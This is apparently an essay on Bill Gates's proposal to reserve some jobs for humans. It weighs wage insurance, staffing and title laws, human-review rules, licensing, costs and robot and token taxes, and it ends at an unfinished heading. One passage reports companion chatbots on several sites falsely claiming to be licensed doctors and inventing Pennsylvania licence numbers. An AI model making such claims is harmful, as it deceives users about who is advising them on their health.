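South Korea issues massage licences only to people who are blind or have severely impaired sight. The practice began under Japanese colonial rule in the 1910s. It lapsed under the American occupation in 1946, and the government restored it in 1963. Of the three cases, it is closest to Gates's economic grounds because it is meant to help people who have few other ways to earn a living.

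In May 2006 the Constitutional Court struck the restriction down, partly because it denied everyone else the freedom to choose this occupation. Blind masseurs protested, some by jumping from a bridge in Seoul, and within months the National Assembly wrote the restriction into statute. The court upheld the new law in 2008, reasoning that massage was practically the only occupation open to blind people.

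Roughly 7,000 people held licences at that time, and estimates of the number of sighted masseurs working illegally ran to well over 100,000. The reservation gave some blind people a livelihood, but most masseurs ignored it. With that much illegal competition, licence holders probably couldn't raise their prices much, which limited both the cost to customers and the benefit to licence holders.

The protests show how strongly people can resist losing a reservation they have built their lives around. The Korean rule can't expire through retirement, because each generation includes new blind people with the same claim to protection. A closed list of builders who were over 50 in 2028, by contrast, would be empty by the mid-2040s. But people on a closed list have just as much reason to resist an early end, and a government that shortened their protection halfway through should expect similar protests.

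### Etzioni's objection

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, accepts Gates's personal grounds for reserving jobs but rejects the economic ones. He wrote in GeekWire that keeping people in their jobs because they have nowhere else to go "protects the job for a while" but makes the service more expensive in the meantime.

The objection that reserving jobs protects workers only "for a while" is weaker than it sounds, because Gates wants the protection to be temporary, and twelve years would cover the rest of a 55-year-old's career. The objection about expense is stronger. In Gates's example, where a worker costs $20 an hour and a robot costs $10, keeping the person costs an extra $19,000 a year.

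Gates had written something like a reply before Etzioni's column appeared. In the abridged essay, he says that critics who call his tax on AI and robots inefficient are "not considering the broader value of work for individuals and society", and that faster innovation will make a little inefficiency affordable. He was defending the tax, but Redmond Channel Partner reads the point as covering Human Reserved too, and the reasoning carries over. But even if a society can afford the inefficiency, it may be able to get the same benefits more cheaply.

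At $20 an hour, the worker earns $38,000 a year. If losing the job would cost them 25% of that, as in Pennsylvania, they would lose $9,500 a year. Customers would be paying $19,000 a year to prevent that loss. The government could instead allow the robot, collect $9,500 a year from the customers and give it to the worker. The customers would still be $9,500 a year better off than under the reservation.

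More generally, let *w* be the worker's hourly wage, *r* the hourly cost of the robot, and *ℓ* the share of earnings the worker would lose. Reserving the job costs less than making up the loss only if

$$w - r < \ell w, \quad \text{or} \quad r > (1 - \ell)\,w$$

With a 25% loss, the reservation is cheaper only if the robot costs more than $15 an hour. With the 41% loss that Leenders and Wallenius found for German men displaced at 55, that threshold falls to $11.80. Gates's robot costs $10, which is below both thresholds, and robots will probably get cheaper.

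The calculation counts only money, so it leaves out dignity and social connection. At a 25% loss, the reservation is worth its price if keeping the old job is worth $9,500 a year more to the worker and everyone around them than taking a worse job with full compensation. At a 41% loss, the extra value needs to be only about $3,400. The lower figure is easy to believe for a person who has spent 35 years becoming good at something. The higher one is harder to believe, though not absurd given what happened in the counties that lost their car plants.

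Reserving the work may take away some of that dignity. A builder who knows that a machine could do the job at half the price, and that only a law prevents it, may not feel as needed as before. Petrol attendants in New Jersey have worked under such a law for more than seventy years, but most of them chose the job knowing about the law.

### Paying displaced workers directly

Etzioni's alternative is to top up the pay of people who end up in worse-paid jobs, which economists call wage insurance. The United States ran a version for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Those aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than their old one, and less than $50,000 a year, could receive half the difference for two years, up to $10,000 in total.

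Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive evaluated the wage insurance programme in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) by comparing people just old enough to qualify with people slightly too young. Eligibility raised the chance of being in work by roughly 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. Total earnings were also higher over the following years, mostly because people went back to work sooner rather than because they found better-paid jobs. The economists calculated that the programme paid for itself, since people in work pay taxes and don't draw unemployment benefits. Congress nevertheless let the wider trade programme lapse in 2022, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers.

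An earlier Canadian trial, the Earnings Supplement Project of the 1990s, was less encouraging. Researchers offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a new full-time job within 26 weeks. Only about one in five received a payment. The offer raised full-time employment by around four percentage points at first, but the effect faded. The Canadian offer was open to displaced workers of all ages, while the American one was for people over 50, which may partly explain the difference.

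Neither scheme would cover much of the loss for Gates's builder. If the builder's $38,000 wage fell by 25%, the American programme would have paid $4,750 a year for two years, or $9,500 in total. By the age of 67 the builder would have lost $114,000. A government could extend the payments to retirement and cover the whole loss. That would cost $114,000, half of the $228,000 that customers would pay to reserve the job for twelve years. The real saving would be smaller, because full cover would weaken the worker's reason to look for a well-paid job.

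Wage insurance is also better targeted. It goes to people who have lost pay, whatever their trade, so it avoids the need to predict who will suffer, a difficulty that Athey and colleagues identified. And because people have to work to receive it, it preserves some of the social connection that Gates values, which an unconditional basic income may not.

Public money can also pay for the move that Gates thinks nobody should demand. Etzioni argued in WIRED in 2017 that displaced workers should go into caregiving, with enough public money to make the pay attractive. In GeekWire he puts the median pay of American care aides at $34,900 and cites official projections of about 765,000 openings a year through 2034. For a builder on $38,000, making up the difference would cost $3,100 a year. Builders could then choose whether to move, and some surely would, though the money can't make them like the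 work.

Wage insurance cannot help people who never find a new job, and in Sweden those people lost the most. If Gates is right that there will be far fewer jobs, more people will be in that position, and wage insurance will mainly help displaced workers compete with one another for the jobs that remain. Reserved work would still employ people in that case. For now, wage insurance looks like the better policy, because two-thirds of displaced construction and maintenance workers find new jobs. A government could prepare a phased reservation and introduce it only if re-employment among older workers fell sharply, though that would be too late for people already out of work.

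## Drawing the line between helping a worker and replacing one

Gates wants teachers and counsellors to stay in charge and use AI to do more, and he wants to bar machines from some other work altogether. Both ideas need a boundary between helping a worker and replacing one. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, treats a job as a bundle of tasks, which is why the boundary is hard to define. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the employer decides how many people to keep for the rest. A tool can therefore improve the job of everyone who uses it and still halve the number of people the employer needs.

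### One clinic under four rules

Suppose a mental health clinic has 160 patients and eight therapists, who each work 40 hours a week. Every patient has an hour-long session each week, which takes up 160 of the 320 hours. Notes and treatment plans take another 80, sorting new referrals by urgency takes 40, and checking on patients between sessions takes 40. The clinic then buys AI that drafts the notes and plans, sorts the referrals, and monitors patients through daily questionnaires. The therapists still check all of this, which takes 40 hours a week instead of the 160 they spent doing it themselves. The clinic now needs 200 hours of therapists' work a week, or five therapists.

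Those five would probably say the software helps them. Sessions now fill four-fifths of their week, up from half. But three of their colleagues have lost their jobs. With the same software, the clinic could have kept all eight therapists and treated 256 patients. A regulator therefore couldn't tell from the software alone whether it would help therapists or replace them.

The clinic could also go further and replace the weekly sessions with exercises and messages that the AI drafts, keeping one therapist to sign them, with 15 minutes a week for each patient. Patients would never talk to a person, though one would still officially be in charge, as Gates wants in a mixed field.

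A government could try to prevent this with any of four rules.

| Rule | What the clinic must do | Therapists it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved job title | Call only people "therapists" | One, or none if it stops using the word |
| Reserved task | Have people hold the sessions | Five |
| Minimum staffing ratio | Employ one therapist for every 20 patients | Eight |
| Required human decision | Have a therapist approve every plan | One |

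Reserving the sessions protects five jobs, but only while the clinic holds them weekly. If it held them every two weeks instead, it would need only three therapists. The staffing ratio protects all eight jobs because it sets the number of therapists per patient, whatever work they do. The therapists could use the 120 hours the AI saves to extend each session to an hour and three-quarters. But the ratio would prevent them from treating more patients. To treat 256, the clinic would have to hire five more therapists, a serious drawback in a town with a waiting list.

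Requiring a human to make the decision protects one job, and that protection weakens as the clinic grows. With 800 patients, the same therapist would have three minutes for each.

The best rule depends on the reason for reserving the work. The government should reserve therapy sessions for human therapists if patients need human contact, or set a staffing ratio if the aim is to protect therapists' jobs. Requiring a person to make the decision suits the argument that someone should answer for the outcome, as a juror does, but it works only if that person really decides.

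### Laws that reserve a title

Oregon has the plainest title rule. House Bill 2748, which legislators passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026, bars AI agents and other nonhuman entities from using titles such as "registered nurse". It does not restrict what the software does, so a hospital could have a program phone patients, ask about their symptoms and tell them when to come in, as long as the program didn't use a nursing title. The law makes it harder for companies to mislead patients, but it does not reserve any nursing work for humans.

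Even titles are hard to police. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a role-playing site, because its chatbots claimed to be licensed professionals. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that a reporter then tried popular companion chatbots, and those on five other sites claimed to be licensed doctors and gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Some were ready-made characters, but the reporter had to create others by describing them, so a state would have to police characters that users can create in a minute.

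California's rule on community college teachers also reserves a title, although its supporters first tried to define what colleges could use AI for. Earlier wording in the California Legislature's *AB2370* (2024) would have barred colleges from using AI to replace faculty in teaching and in regular contact with students. Colleges could have used it only as a "peripheral tool" for purposes such as course development, assessment and tutoring. Wendy Brill-Wynkoop, president of the faculty association that sponsored the bill, told EdSurge that some legislators would not support an earlier version.

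The enacted law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2370*, requires only that the "instructor of record" for a course be a person with the minimum qualifications to teach it. Government Technology's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI* notes that the law doesn't mention AI grading or tutoring. The law also sets no penalty or maximum class size. A college could name one qualified professor for a course of 2,000 students, let AI explain the material and mark the essays, and still comply.

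California has since extended this approach twice. A 2025 law covers community college librarians, counsellors and several other kinds of staff, and a 2026 law, SB 928, covers faculty at California State University's 22 campuses, according to the California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928* (2026). The final text, the California Legislature's *SB 928* (2026), expressly lets university employees use AI when providing services to students, so a campus counselling service could run much like the clinic with one therapist.

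### Illinois and the reserved task

Illinois comes closest to reserving a task for humans. The state's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may produce a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. It may also handle scheduling, billing and therapy notes, and it may analyse anonymised data on clients' progress if a professional reviews the results. Clients must consent in writing before a therapist uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session.

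In the example clinic, AI could keep drafting notes and plans. It would probably have to stop sorting referrals if it questioned patients itself, and it would probably have to stop monitoring patients if the questionnaires were meant to detect their moods. If therapists took those two tasks back, the clinic would need 260 hours of work a week, or six and a half therapists instead of five. The version in which one therapist signs AI-drafted messages would probably be illegal, because the Act lets AI assist only with work that involves no therapeutic communication.

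The Act therefore reserves the conversation for a person but requires only a human decision on the treatment plan. It doesn't define "review" or limit how many plans one therapist can approve.

The state's professional regulator can, after a hearing, fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, with the amount depending partly on the harm done. If each therapist costs the clinic $80,000 a year, cutting from eight therapists to one saves $560,000 a year, so a single fine would be a minor expense. If the regulator treated each of the 160 patients as a separate violation, the fines could reach $1.6 million. The Act does not define what counts as one violation, so how well it deters clinics depends heavily on how the regulator counts violations.

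The Act also exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A company might argue that its comforting chatbot qualifies, and the reserved task would then depend on a title after all. Bob Morgan, one of the law's sponsors, said people would still have access to relaxation and calming apps. Supporters may well want that exemption, since an app may be better than nothing for someone who can't find a therapist.

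Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Nevada have bans similar to the one in Illinois (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). All seven states have gone further than Gates, who would allow AI in therapy under human direction.

### Rules that count people

Trains have the clearest staffing minimum. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety in the United States, adopted a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains, with exceptions and a procedure for approving smaller crews. The agency had dropped an earlier version in 2019 because it lacked reliable evidence that two people were safer than one. Any staffing rule that a government justifies by safety loses that justification once the work can be done as safely with fewer people, or none, even if the workers still have their own reasons for wanting the rule.

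Rules for trucks have met more resistance. California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the college laws, vetoed the truck bills in 2023 and 2024. A driver in every truck would cancel most of the savings from driverless trucks, while the college laws let institutions automate nearly everything except the post itself. No one registered opposition to SB 928 with the Assembly committee, and the university took no position on it. Politicians can easily agree to a reservation that costs employers almost nothing, but it probably protects very few jobs.

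Childcare, which Gates would reserve permanently, already has a staffing minimum in much of the United States. California generally requires one adult for every four infants in a childcare centre. Legislators wrote these rules to keep children safe, but a centre that bought robots would still need the same number of adults. A government could therefore reserve much of this work by keeping its current rules.

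In *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets* (2011), Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao found that stricter childcare rules reduced the number of centres, especially in low-income areas, and improved quality, mainly in high-income areas. A staffing ratio for therapists could similarly improve care for people who can afford it and leave fewer clinics for those who can't.

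### When a person only has to approve

The rule requiring a human decision is the easiest of the four to satisfy on paper. Fong warns about token compliance, and Canadian HR Reporter asks what would stop employers from "automating around the edges". In an extreme case, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, using a system that flagged claims for denial and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the therapist in the example could approve plans for all 160 patients in just over three minutes. Cigna disputed ProPublica's description of the process.

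Reviewers may rarely intervene even when they aren't under much time pressure. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

Reviewers who rarely disagree with a program may still be paying attention, since a conscientious reviewer will nearly always agree with a program that is nearly always right. Researchers can tell attentive reviewers from inattentive ones by planting errors, as Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the scans correctly.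 When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%.

Training people to use AI doesn't solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Those shown chatbot advice with deliberate errors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those shown advice without errors.

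Both experiments included far more errors than a good system would make. If a future system got one treatment plan in a thousand wrong, the therapist who signs 160 plans a week would see a bad one about every six weeks. Staying alert would probably be harder than it was in any of these studies. Experience helped in the mammogram study, but therapists who have only signed the machine's plans may never gain much experience of writing their own.

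The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green has made the fullest case against relying on reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Worse, the policies give governments an excuse to adopt flawed systems, because a human reviewer makes a system look safe and can take the blame when it fails. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that people can actually oversee it. The public could then review the evidence.

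A regulator could keep testing after adoption. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. A health regulator could plant a few bad treatment plans each month and measure how many the therapist catches. An employer could not pass that test just by keeping a person on the payroll. Courts can also check whether a person did more than sign off on a decision. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court treated Uber's dismissal of several drivers as automated decisions, because the staff involved had done little more than a token review.

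These remedies make sure somebody checks the machine. They do nothing for a patient who wanted to talk to a person, and they protect only as many jobs as the checking requires. Reserving a task for people or setting a staffing ratio would serve either of Gates's reasons better than requiring a signature.

### Who would write the rules

GeekWire quotes Gates as saying that the criteria for Human Reserved "will need to be worked out in public". In the abridged essay, he describes a democratic process involving politicians and other public officials, community leaders, and people who work in education and health. He doesn't want AI companies to lead it, because some of the issues are outside their expertise and aren't theirs to decide in a democracy. But educators and health workers also have an interest in the outcome, since they might get reserved jobs. Gates doesn't mention patients, pupils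 or parents, who would have to live with the service and often pay for it.

The existing laws suggest how such a process might go. The Illinois regulator drafted its therapy law with legislators and the state branch of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members the law protects. The regulator's announcement, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), says that the law protects providers' jobs as well as patients. In California, a community college faculty association sponsored the first college law. The California Faculty Association and the state's labour federation sponsored SB 928 and told the Assembly committee that it was essential both to protect jobs and to preserve the human element in education.

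The California Faculty Association has given at least $3.4 million since 2020 to people running for state office, including sitting legislators, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*. Senator Sabrina Cervantes, who wrote all three college laws, has received at least $64,650 from the association since 2016. The donations don't make the laws wrong, and teachers know things about teaching that legislators don't. But legislators are more likely to hear from an organised profession than from students who might prefer a cheaper course.

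Occupational licensing provides much more evidence of what happens when workers help write the rules for their own jobs. Licensing laws make it illegal to do a job without the state's permission. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, found that the share of American workers who needed a state licence had risen from under 5% in the early 1950s to about 25%. The studies it reviewed found that licensing raised prices by 3% to 16%. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar unlicensed workers.

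Higher prices are sometimes worth paying for better service. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Mark Anderson and colleagues found that fewer mothers died in childbirth after American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. But in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new air force recruits from different states and found that those from states with stricter dental licensing had no better teeth, although dentists there charged more.

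Dentists also show how a profession can expand the work reserved for its members. When people without dental licences began offering teeth whitening in North Carolina, often at lower prices, the state's dental board sent at least 47 official letters telling them to stop. Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates has no immunity from competition law unless the state actively supervises it. Most boards have this conflict of interest. Rebecca Haw Allensworth found in *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) that state laws gave members of the licensed profession a majority on 85% of American licensing boards.

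Unlike a licence, which keeps unlicensed people out of a job, a pure Human Reserved rule would keep out only machines. Anyone could still train as a caregiver, which would limit how far wages and prices rose. But the Illinois and California laws require a licensed professional or a person with minimum qualifications, so they exclude unqualified people as well as machines. Gates's 55-year-old builder could not move into reserved therapy work without years of study. A government that wanted reserved jobs to absorb displaced workers would have to keep entry requirements low, and the professions that help write the rules would have good reason to raise them.

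One safeguard would be to give patients, students and taxpayers most of the seats on whatever body chooses the jobs, with practising workers as advisers. The body could also be required to justify each reservation again every few years, so that protection wouldn't become permanent by default. Neither safeguard would stop lobbying completely, but the dental board shows how badly things can go when a profession has the seats and the power to enforce its own boundary.

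### Political uptake since August 2026

Legislators were reserving posts for people before Gates named the idea. SB 928 became law on 27 August 2026, the day after he published his essay, but the Assembly committee had considered it in June, and it copies a community college law from 2024.

Other proposals from the autumn share some of Gates's aims but would not reserve jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would pay for work in construction, childcare and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. The bill would create jobs for people without barring machines from any work. CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* reported that unions pressed Newsom around Labor Day to sign AI protections for workers. In early December Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, demanded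 an immediate pause on advanced AI systems that pose catastrophic risks, a demand about safety rather than reserving classrooms for teachers.

Gates himself has made the most direct attempt to turn Human Reserved into policy. In an open letter of 4 December, he asked the incoming Congress to identify the kinds of work that "should be reserved for humans" (quoted in Marsano, 2026, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*). The request is part of a seven-point agenda for the first 100 days, which begin in January 2027.

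Teaching is among the jobs Gates asks Congress to consider reserving for humans (Fried, 2026, *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*). In August he had described education as a mixed field. He may mean only that a person should stay in charge of each class, but Congress would still have to decide how many pupils that person could have and how much of the teaching AI could do.

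## Who pays for reserved work, and what happens when other countries automate

At Gates's figures of $20 an hour for a worker and $10 for a robot, a rule that keeps the worker costs an extra $20,000 over a year of fifty 40-hour weeks. The difference will probably grow, because Gates expects the cost of robots to become "dramatically lower".

| Robot's cost per hour | Extra cost of a person per hour | Extra cost per year |
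|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $20,000 |
| $8 | $12 | $24,000 |
| $4 | $16 | $32,000 |
| $1 | $19 | $38,000 |

If the robot's cost stayed at $10 an hour, protecting a 55-year-old's job until 67 would cost $240,000. If it fell by 20% a year, the total would be about $387,000. Even if robots became free, the extra cost couldn't exceed the worker's pay of $40,000 a year unless that pay rose.

The United States has 170.3 million jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). If the $20,000 gap applied to 40% of them, the most Gates can imagine reserving, the cost would be about $1.4 trillion a year, or roughly 4% of national output. Robots can't yet do most of those jobs at $10 an hour, so the cost today would be far lower. But if Gates's forecast came true, the cost would approach $1.4 trillion a year, which is more than "a little inefficiency".

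Reserving jobs for people wouldn't raise prices on the day it began. Customers would keep paying for a $20 worker and miss the price cut that automation would have brought, so the cost is easy to overlook. Customers bear most of this cost when every firm in a market has to employ people. Employers bear it when they can't raise their prices, and some will close.

In American long-term care, taxpayers would bear much of the cost, because the largest payer is Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. States set Medicaid's payment rates. If a state kept its rate low because a robot could do the work for less, but the law still required a person, care agencies would take fewer Medicaid clients. Those clients would then wait longer or go without care. Hundreds of thousands of Americans are already on waiting lists for home care through Medicaid.

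### Why human services get relatively more expensive

Even if robots stopped getting cheaper, reserved work would probably become more expensive compared with other things. William Baumol and William Bowen explained why in *Performing Arts* (1966), a study of theatre and orchestra finances. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces far more per hour. Orchestras still have to raise musicians' pay to keep them from leaving for other work, so concerts cost more. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

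Suppose an hour of work pays $20 and produces either an hour of care or ten padlocks. The care costs $20 and a padlock costs $2. Padlock makers then learn to make twenty an hour, and their pay doubles to $40. A padlock still costs $2, but care agencies now have to pay $40 an hour to keep their staff. An hour of care now costs as much as twenty padlocks, up from ten.

If productivity grows by 2% a year everywhere except in care, the relative price of care doubles in about 35 years. At 7% a year, which an AI boom might conceivably bring, it doubles in about ten. In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), William Nordhaus found that in American industries from 1948 to 2001, prices rose about one percentage point faster where productivity grew one point more slowly.

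Baumol didn't conclude that societies would have to give up such services. In the example, an hour's pay still buys an hour of care and now buys twice as many padlocks, so people can afford the same care and more of everything else. This is probably the best support for Gates's view that a richer society can afford to keep people employed.

But Baumol's reasoning assumes that pay rises with productivity, and the padlock makers' pay rose because employers still needed them. If machines make padlocks without people, the former padlock makers may look for care work and hold down wages there. Care could then stay at $20 an hour, but a family with no wages couldn't afford it. Most of the gains would go to the owners of the machines, so many families would get human care only if the government taxed those gains to pay for it.

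### Whether enough caregivers are available

Oren Etzioni mainly objects that reserving care "assumes there's a human being available". He argues in GeekWire that care jobs keep coming open because they pay so little. He adds that a third of home care aides are immigrants, and that tighter immigration enforcement could reduce their numbers. Where there are no spare caregivers, requiring human care means that only the families who can outbid others will get it.

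Etzioni would pay for enough aides to cover the hours that need a person and let machines cover the rest. His example is Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old who lives alone on the coast of Washington State with an AI companion called ElliQ. It starts a conversation with her about eight times a day and encourages her to drink fluids and move around. Etzioni discloses that he sits on ElliQ's board, so he has an interest in allowing such machines in care.

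His two main figures are accurate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* gives median pay of $34,900 in May 2024 and projects about 765,800 openings a year until 2034. But most of these openings come from turnover, and they don't mean that the jobs will go unfilled. The bureau expects the number of aides to grow by 739,800 over the decade, or about 74,000 a year. The other 690,000 or so openings each year, equivalent to about 16% of the current workforce of 4.35 million, come from aides who change occupation or stop working.

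The bureau updated its projections the day after Gates's essay appeared. It now expects 847,300 more aides by 2035, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). The bureau never projects an overall labour shortage, according to its technical notes, because its method assumes full employment. The method also assumes that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past.

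Gates rejects both assumptions. If he is right, many displaced workers will need jobs, and caregivers should be easier to find. Even the bureau expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 752,100 by 2035, nearly as many as it expects care to add. So Etzioni's objection is strongest if Gates is wrong about mass unemployment. If Gates is right, filling the jobs would depend on whether displaced workers would take them at a wage that somebody is willing to pay.

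### What higher pay would achieve

Construction labourers earned a median of $46,730 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the most job growth*. A typical labourer who became an aide would lose $11,830 a year, or about a quarter of their pay. To close the gap, aides' pay would have to rise by 34%, from $16.78 an hour to about $22.50.

An agency could hardly pay former builders $22.50 an hour and everyone else $16.78. Raising the pay of all 4.35 million aides would cost about $51 billion a year before payroll tax if they all worked full time, but many work part time, so the actual cost would be lower. Most of the money would go to people already in the job, so the raise would be an expensive way to recruit builders, but it would help some of the country's lowest-paid workers.

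Aides' pay and employment have risen together before. Their median pay was $23,130 in 2017, according to an older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health Aides and Personal Care Aides*, and had risen 51% by 2024, while consumer prices rose about 28%. The number of aides grew by nearly half between 2016 and 2024. However, growing demand for home care would also have raised both pay and employment, so we can't tell from these figures how many people the higher pay attracted.

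The evidence that better pay keeps existing workers is stronger. In *Living Wages and Retention of Homecare Workers in San Francisco* (2005), Candace Howes studied home care in the city, where pay nearly doubled between 1997 and 2002 and the share of new workers who stayed at least a year rose from 39% to 74%. Nationally, if better pay prevented a quarter of departures, about 170,000 more aides would stay each year, without any builders having to change careers. That is more than twice the annual growth the bureau projected.

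Krista Ruffini found something similar in American nursing homes, in *Worker Earnings, Service Quality, and Firm Profitability*. Where minimum wages rose, low-paid staff stayed longer and fewer residents died. But the homes protected their profits by attracting residents who could pay more and charging them higher prices. Without public money, higher pay could therefore lead to what Etzioni fears, with the best human care going to families who can afford it.

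### Whether the tax system favors robots

Gates defends his tax on AI tokens and robots by arguing that the current tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", because employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually deduct the full cost of a robot immediately.

Both facts are right. Employers pay payroll taxes of 7.65% on most wages, with 6.2% going to Social Security and 1.45% to Medicare, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 751, Social Security and Medicare withholding rates*. In 2026 the Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of each person's pay. A permanent rule lets businesses deduct the full cost of eligible equipment in the first year if they acquired it after 19 January 2025 (IRS, 2026).

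To see how much these rules matter, suppose a company can either employ someone at $40,000 a year for five years or buy a $200,000 robot that does the same work for five years. The company pays 21% federal tax on its profits.

| | Worker | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wages or purchase price | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $15,300 | $0 |
| Profit tax saved through deductions | $45,213 | $42,000 |
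| Final cost | $170,087 | $158,000 |

The robot is $12,087 cheaper, entirely because of the payroll tax. The write-off gives it no advantage here, because companies also deduct wages in full when they pay them. Michel (2026) makes this point in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He adds that economists generally think workers bear the payroll tax through lower wages. If so, the tax may not discourage hiring much. A company that borrows to buy the robot can usually deduct the interest too, which does favor the robot.

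Other economists see a much larger bias. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with an optimal one would raise employment by 4.02%. They put the effective tax rate at around 25% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software. Michel replies that the 5% figure is so low mainly because they mishandled the timing of deductions.

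Whoever is right, the tax advantage is small next to the difference in price. Payroll tax adds $1.53 an hour to the cost of a $20 worker, while the robot costs $10 an hour less than the wage. The government would have to tax the robot at 115% to make the two cost the same. If the robot's cost fell to $4, the rate would have to be nearly 440%. A tax of a few per cent could save jobs where a person and a machine already cost nearly the same, which fits Gates's claim that it would slow automation "a little", but it couldn't replace a reservation.

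A tax on robots could help cover the extra cost of reserved jobs. A 10% tax on robots that cost $10 an hour would raise $2,000 a year from each, so ten robots would cover the extra $20,000 a year that one reserved job costs. If robots cost $4 an hour, each would raise only $800 and the reserved job would cost an extra $32,000, so it would take forty. Gates doesn't propose spending any of the revenue on reserved jobs. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, quotes him as saying that help should reach people who lose jobs, hours or wages, and communities with concentrated losses.

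### What a token tax would hit

Etzioni supports the robot tax but would drop the token tax, because tokens measure how much people use AI, not how many jobs it replaces. He argues that a class of students with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, while a model that replaces a 40-person customer service centre might use relatively few. A token tax would therefore fall hardest on education, which Gates wants to protect. Gates says he would target the tax to avoid this, but the government would then need to know what each customer was using AI for.

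Tokens are also getting cheaper. Etzioni cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. A 2% tax would have raised 40 cents on those tokens at first and about a seventh of a cent two years later. People use far more tokens as the price falls, so total revenue might still grow, but not necessarily in proportion to the number of jobs lost.

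The House bill that would tax tokens to fund jobs, introduced in August 2026, tries to deal with some of these problems. Companies would pay the higher of two taxes, one on the value of the tokens and one on their revenue from AI. Representative Greg Casar, who wrote the bill, told The New York Times in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* that this would stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token. The rates start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue and rise with unemployment, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. A school's AI tutor would still face the same rate as a customer service bot.

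Economists who care most about growth would tax almost the opposite uses of AI from the ones Gates would tax. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favor taxing tokens when consumers buy AI services and exempting purchases by businesses, so that the tax doesn't raise the cost of producing other goods and services. A student's chatbot subscription would be taxable, while a company that replaced its customer service staff with AI would pay no token tax. This might be a sensible way to raise money, but it would do little to slow the replacement of workers.

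Discouraging AI and raising revenue are hard to combine in one tax. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax high enough to discourage AI shrinks its own revenue, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. They prefer taxing capital income more effectively, which would reach the owners of the machines without anyone having to define a token. Defining a robot is no easier. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

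Etzioni also thinks a token tax would be impossible to collect, because AI runs on laptops and on servers in countries that won't cooperate, and every dollar of tax makes a Chinese model look cheaper. He is too pessimistic about commercial services. The European Union has charged value-added tax on digital services from foreign companies since 2003, based on where the customer lives. But he is right about models that people download and run themselves. Casar's bill would tax companies that deploy such models to cut workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. Tax inspectors would then have to determine why each company had fewer staff.

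### Work that can move abroad

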